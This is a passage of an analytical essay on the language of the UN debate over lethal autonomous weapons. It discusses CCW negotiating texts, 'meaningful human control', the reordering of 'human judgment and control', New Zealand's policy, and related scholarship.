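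The article's references also include two American research projects that were not directly about weapons. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was a language model trained on a large collection of people's judgements to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme aimed to give computers the ordinary knowledge that people rarely state. Such projects are relevant to "ethical" war because a military could one day claim that its weapons share the public's moral sense. But the judgements in Delphi came mostly from civilian life, where killing a stranger is about the worst thing a person can do. War permits killing the enemy, so a designer who wanted to put Delphi's morals into a weapon would have to add that exception by hand.

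Arkin has a good answer to this. The laws of war deliberately leave aside who is right and who chose the enemy, and they bind both sides equally. A civilian in an unjust war is still better off facing a weapon that complies with them. Schmitt's argument shows that a lawful weapon doesn't make a war just, but not that lawful weapons are no better than unlawful ones. A critic who opposes them needs a further reason, such as the worry that they could make wars more frequent. Schmitt's politics also make him an awkward ally, though Moses, who has written in defence of pacifism, can use his diagnosis without sharing them.

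The question of who sets the rules also arises in more recent work on military ethics. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) argues that militaries increasingly treat the question of permissible civilian harm as a calculation of "collateral damage", the percentage of civilians an attack might harm. Software can calculate this percentage quickly, but an officer or a minister has to decide what percentage is acceptable, and that decision is easy to overlook once it is a setting in the software.

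DARPA now has a programme called ASIMOV to study how well autonomous weapons could keep to ethical standards. The New Republic reported that the agency's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Some of the money was for hiring philosophers. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, told the magazine that many philosophers were unemployed, but he wondered how many would want to work for the military.

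## What does the work add to the dispute over "killer robots" and "meaningful human control" at the UN?

Moses and Ford contribute a way of reading the language of the UN dispute and some commentary on New Zealand's policy. Their approach suits the subject, because in 2026 diplomats in Geneva spent days arguing over single words, and at one point over the order of four words. But the pair seem never to have published a corpus study of what states say about autonomous weapons at the UN, and the University of Canterbury's account of the project gives no results for diplomatic statements.

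### The talks and the veto

The CCW consists of a general treaty and five protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed states to draft for three years without agreeing whether the result would be legally binding.

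By September 2026, 76 states wanted to begin negotiations on the basis of that draft, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots (formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots). Seventy of them are CCW members, or 55% of the membership. That would be enough to win a vote, but a single objection can block a decision in the CCW. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March.

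On 5 September the expert group agreed on a final report that includes a definition of LAWS, which Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, the Dutch chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon to attack it, the weapon apparently falls outside the definition. If they specify a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon chooses which ones to attack, it falls inside. Moses and Ford's question about who specifies the enemy applies in both cases, since somebody has to describe the class too.

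A Review Conference of all the CCW's members then met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference ended with a promise to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding.

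Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through that last night. States had started the week with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate".

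Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one thinks of treaties. It supports Moses and Ford's premise that the words of this debate are worth studying closely. It also shows a limit to that premise, because the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" recorded a disagreement that already existed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. If so, Russia objected to the commitment, and any synonym that carried it would have failed too.

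In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, states vote by majority, and large majorities have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved one by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots announced a similar result in 2026 in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But such resolutions don't bind states, and the Assembly has so far left the drafting of rules to the CCW.

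### Where the two phrases came from

Journalists and academics were writing about "killer robots" well before there was a campaign against them. Human Rights Watch used the term in the subtitle of its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and a coalition of campaign groups put it in its name in 2013. That year Article 36, a small British disarmament group in the coalition, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. So the same circle of people brought into the diplomatic debate both a phrase that could frighten the public and a standard that governments could require.

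Campaigners choose between these two ways of speaking according to their audience. The phrase "killer robots" doesn't appear in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered to the expert group on 1 September. Six days later, Human Rights Watch (2026) introduced the weapons to general readers as "colloquially known as killer robots". This is reasonable, because a newspaper reader understands "killer robot" at once, whereas "lethal autonomous weapons system" needs explaining, and a campaign that few people can follow won't put much pressure on a minister. The drawback of "killer robot" is its association with *The Terminator*, which Fletcher pointed out.

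Stop Killer Robots defends "meaningful human control" with an argument about blame. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that nobody can be properly responsible for an attack without meaningful control over the weapon, and that such control requires the user to understand how the system functions. Suppose a commander launches a drone without knowing what it will treat as a target, and it kills a family. A court could hardly convict the commander of choosing to kill them, and it can't put the drone on trial. Requiring meaningful human control is meant to prevent this situation.

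The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the expert group took into 2026, nonetheless uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". This wording has some merit, because a torpedo in the open sea and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision, but it also lets each military judge what is appropriate in its own context. In September, two organisations held a side event at the talks on what they called the retreat from "meaningful", according to the programme published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026).

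The United States would not accept "human control" even without the word "meaningful". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a newsletter of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that in March the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected this as too weak. Good faith describes an officer's state of mind, so an officer could act in good faith while launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

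The choice between these words also matters outside the UN. Varella connects the American position to a dispute earlier in 2026, when the US government penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the military. Its contract reportedly forbids using its system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction applies only if another document requires such control. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. On a strictly literal reading, the contract clause might therefore restrict very little.

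### Four words in a different order

The expert group spent much of its September session on a small change to the central paragraph of its draft. The earlier version required "human judgment and control", which the chair proposed changing to "control and human judgment". "Human" can describe both nouns in the earlier wording but describes only "judgment" in the chair's, so the control could belong to software or to an organisation's procedures.

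Delegates understood this. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old order made it easy to infer a duty of continuous human control over the weapon. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but would accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch asked states to put "human" before both nouns.

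A suspicious reader might see the manoeuvre as a way to remove people from the decision while keeping the reassuring words. Bangladesh came close to this view when it warned that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural". But some of the resistance had a practical basis. Singapore objected to a related proposal to require that people be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate argued that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and that no person can usefully intervene in that time.

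The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, offered a way round the problem. It told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. For the air-defence system, this could mean that officers decide beforehand what it may shoot at, over what area and for how long. The draft listed such measures, including the ability to switch the weapon off. The ICRC's account of human control is probably the most useful in the debate, because an engineer or a military lawyer could check whether a weapon meets it. The ICRC also insisted that the measures not be optional, whereas Canada didn't regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

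Agreeing on the words did not settle what they require. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last afternoon that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't demand constant direct control. A few days later Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text affirms the need for "human control and judgment". Unless delegates changed the word order again in the final hours, the campaigners had moved "human" back in front of "control" when summarising a text they had failed to amend.

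Human Rights Watch also lists what Russia, the United States and others got removed from the report: references to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. These cuts may matter more than the word order, because the missing words described conditions that human judgement needs. For example, a commander can't anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon.

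### What a corpus study would have to deal with

Moses and Ford's methods could help to explain this kind of dispute, and a researcher could begin more easily now than in 2020 because the UN offers automatic transcripts of the sessions, both as plain text and in a machine-readable format. The transcripts aren't official records, and the software often writes the abbreviation LAWS as "laws", so a search for the weapons also finds mentions of legislation.

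A simple word count would miss the September dispute because "human judgment and control" and "control and human judgment" contain the same four words, but a concordance would show the difference in word order.

The researcher would then have to decide how much weight to give each speaker. In March 2026 Russia spoke more often than any other state, and Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times, according to Automated Decision Research. In September Brazil delivered a joint statement for 47 countries. If every speech counts once, those 47 countries together carry less weight than Russia alone. The retweets raise a similar problem, but leaving out the copies would be the wrong solution here, because a government that signs a joint statement is telling the others where it stands.

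### What other scholars found

Other researchers have studied the UN debate directly. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Thea Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter examined CCW statements for the values that states appeal to. They used value sensitive design, which tries to build moral values into a technology during its design. They saw little room for consensus on the central terms, because governments were pursuing different interests. The arguments of 2026 support their view, since Portugal and Britain would give an engineer different specifications for building "human control" into a weapon.

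Anna-Katharina Ferl's *Imagining Meaningful Human Control* (2023) is about narratives of human control in the expert group. Like *Encoding the Enemy*, it appeared in *Global Society*. It examines how talk about control can make future warfare look legitimate or illegitimate, a concern close to Moses and Ford's. If every side promises human control, the promise can reassure the public about a weapon as easily as restrict it. Moses and Ford make a similar argument about the phrase "save lives". But Ferl's subject is diplomacy, and her work doesn't show that robot makers' advertising influences anyone.

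In *Locating LAWS*, John Williams (2021) makes a different criticism of "meaningful human control", that it relies on a narrow idea of the human. It matters a good deal to a villager under a drone whether the person in control speaks the local language, or can tell a wedding from a gathering of fighters, but diplomats discuss whether "a human" will be in control as if any human would do. His criticism fits well with Moses and Ford's use of Schmitt, because a requirement of human control leaves the choice of enemy with whoever operates the weapon.

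Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek's *When stigmatization does not work* (2023) is the hardest of these works to reconcile with the robot-dog article. They blame the campaign's failure to win a ban after ten years on its strategy of presenting the weapons in the most alarming way possible. Campaigners had used stigma successfully against landmines and cluster munitions, but autonomous weapons are a more complicated technology with a wider range of military uses. Moses and Ford worry that friendly images make robots acceptable. If a decade of frightening images did not persuade the major military powers, there is less reason to think that images of dancing robots will. Both accounts can be right if images influence the public but not defence ministries, though neither work tests this.

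A simpler explanation for the campaign's lack of a treaty is that it has failed to persuade a few powerful states, each of which has a veto in the CCW. Its language has hardly prevented it from persuading other governments, since Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. Supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties avoided the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008, and Human Rights Watch has suggested doing the same for autonomous weapons. A fair test of the "killer robots" frame would have to compare campaigns that faced the same voting rule.

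The ICRC agrees almost entirely with Moses and Ford about the promise of humane war. In a paper urging states to act early, it says that promoters of new weapons often claim the weapons will be more humane and more precise, yet the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a serious objection from an organisation that works in those wars. But it doesn't show that the technology caused the devastation, since a government that cares little about civilians can destroy a city with or without precise weapons.

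### New Zealand's position

Moses and Ford's policy writing is mostly about New Zealand, their own country. In August 2021 they and Troath argued in The Conversation that New Zealand could take a global lead in controlling killer robots, and asked why it wasn't doing so. It is a plausible leader because it is a small state with a strong record in nuclear disarmament and no large arms industry to protect. That November, its government adopted a policy of seeking an international ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on others.

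That policy soon conflicted with New Zealand's defence relationships. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS pact, held a trial in Britain in which drones and ground vehicles used shared AI to detect and track targets. Moses and Troath responded by asking in an article where New Zealand's policy on such weapons was. The question was awkward because New Zealand was considering whether to join the part of the pact that covers advanced technology. Its forces need equipment that works with their partners' equipment, but its diplomats are asking for limits that some of those partners resist.

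The 2026 talks suggest that the problem remains. In September, New Zealand proposed that an operator's duty shouldn't end with deciding that an attack is lawful, and that the operator should also have to act on that decision. The ICRC supported the point. Britain backed the new word order, and the United States worked to weaken the text. Automated Decision Research doesn't list New Zealand among the most active speakers in March, though the number of speeches is a crude measure of leadership.

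Moses and Ford's public talk on contested ideas of human control doesn't seem to have led to a published paper, which is a pity, because New Zealand would make a good case study. A government can demand human control in Geneva and join an ally's trial a month later without contradicting itself, as long as the ally also promises human control and no one asks either of them to define it. A researcher could compare how the country's UN statements and defence documents use the word "control". Ford's collections include political and military texts, so the project may already hold some of the material.
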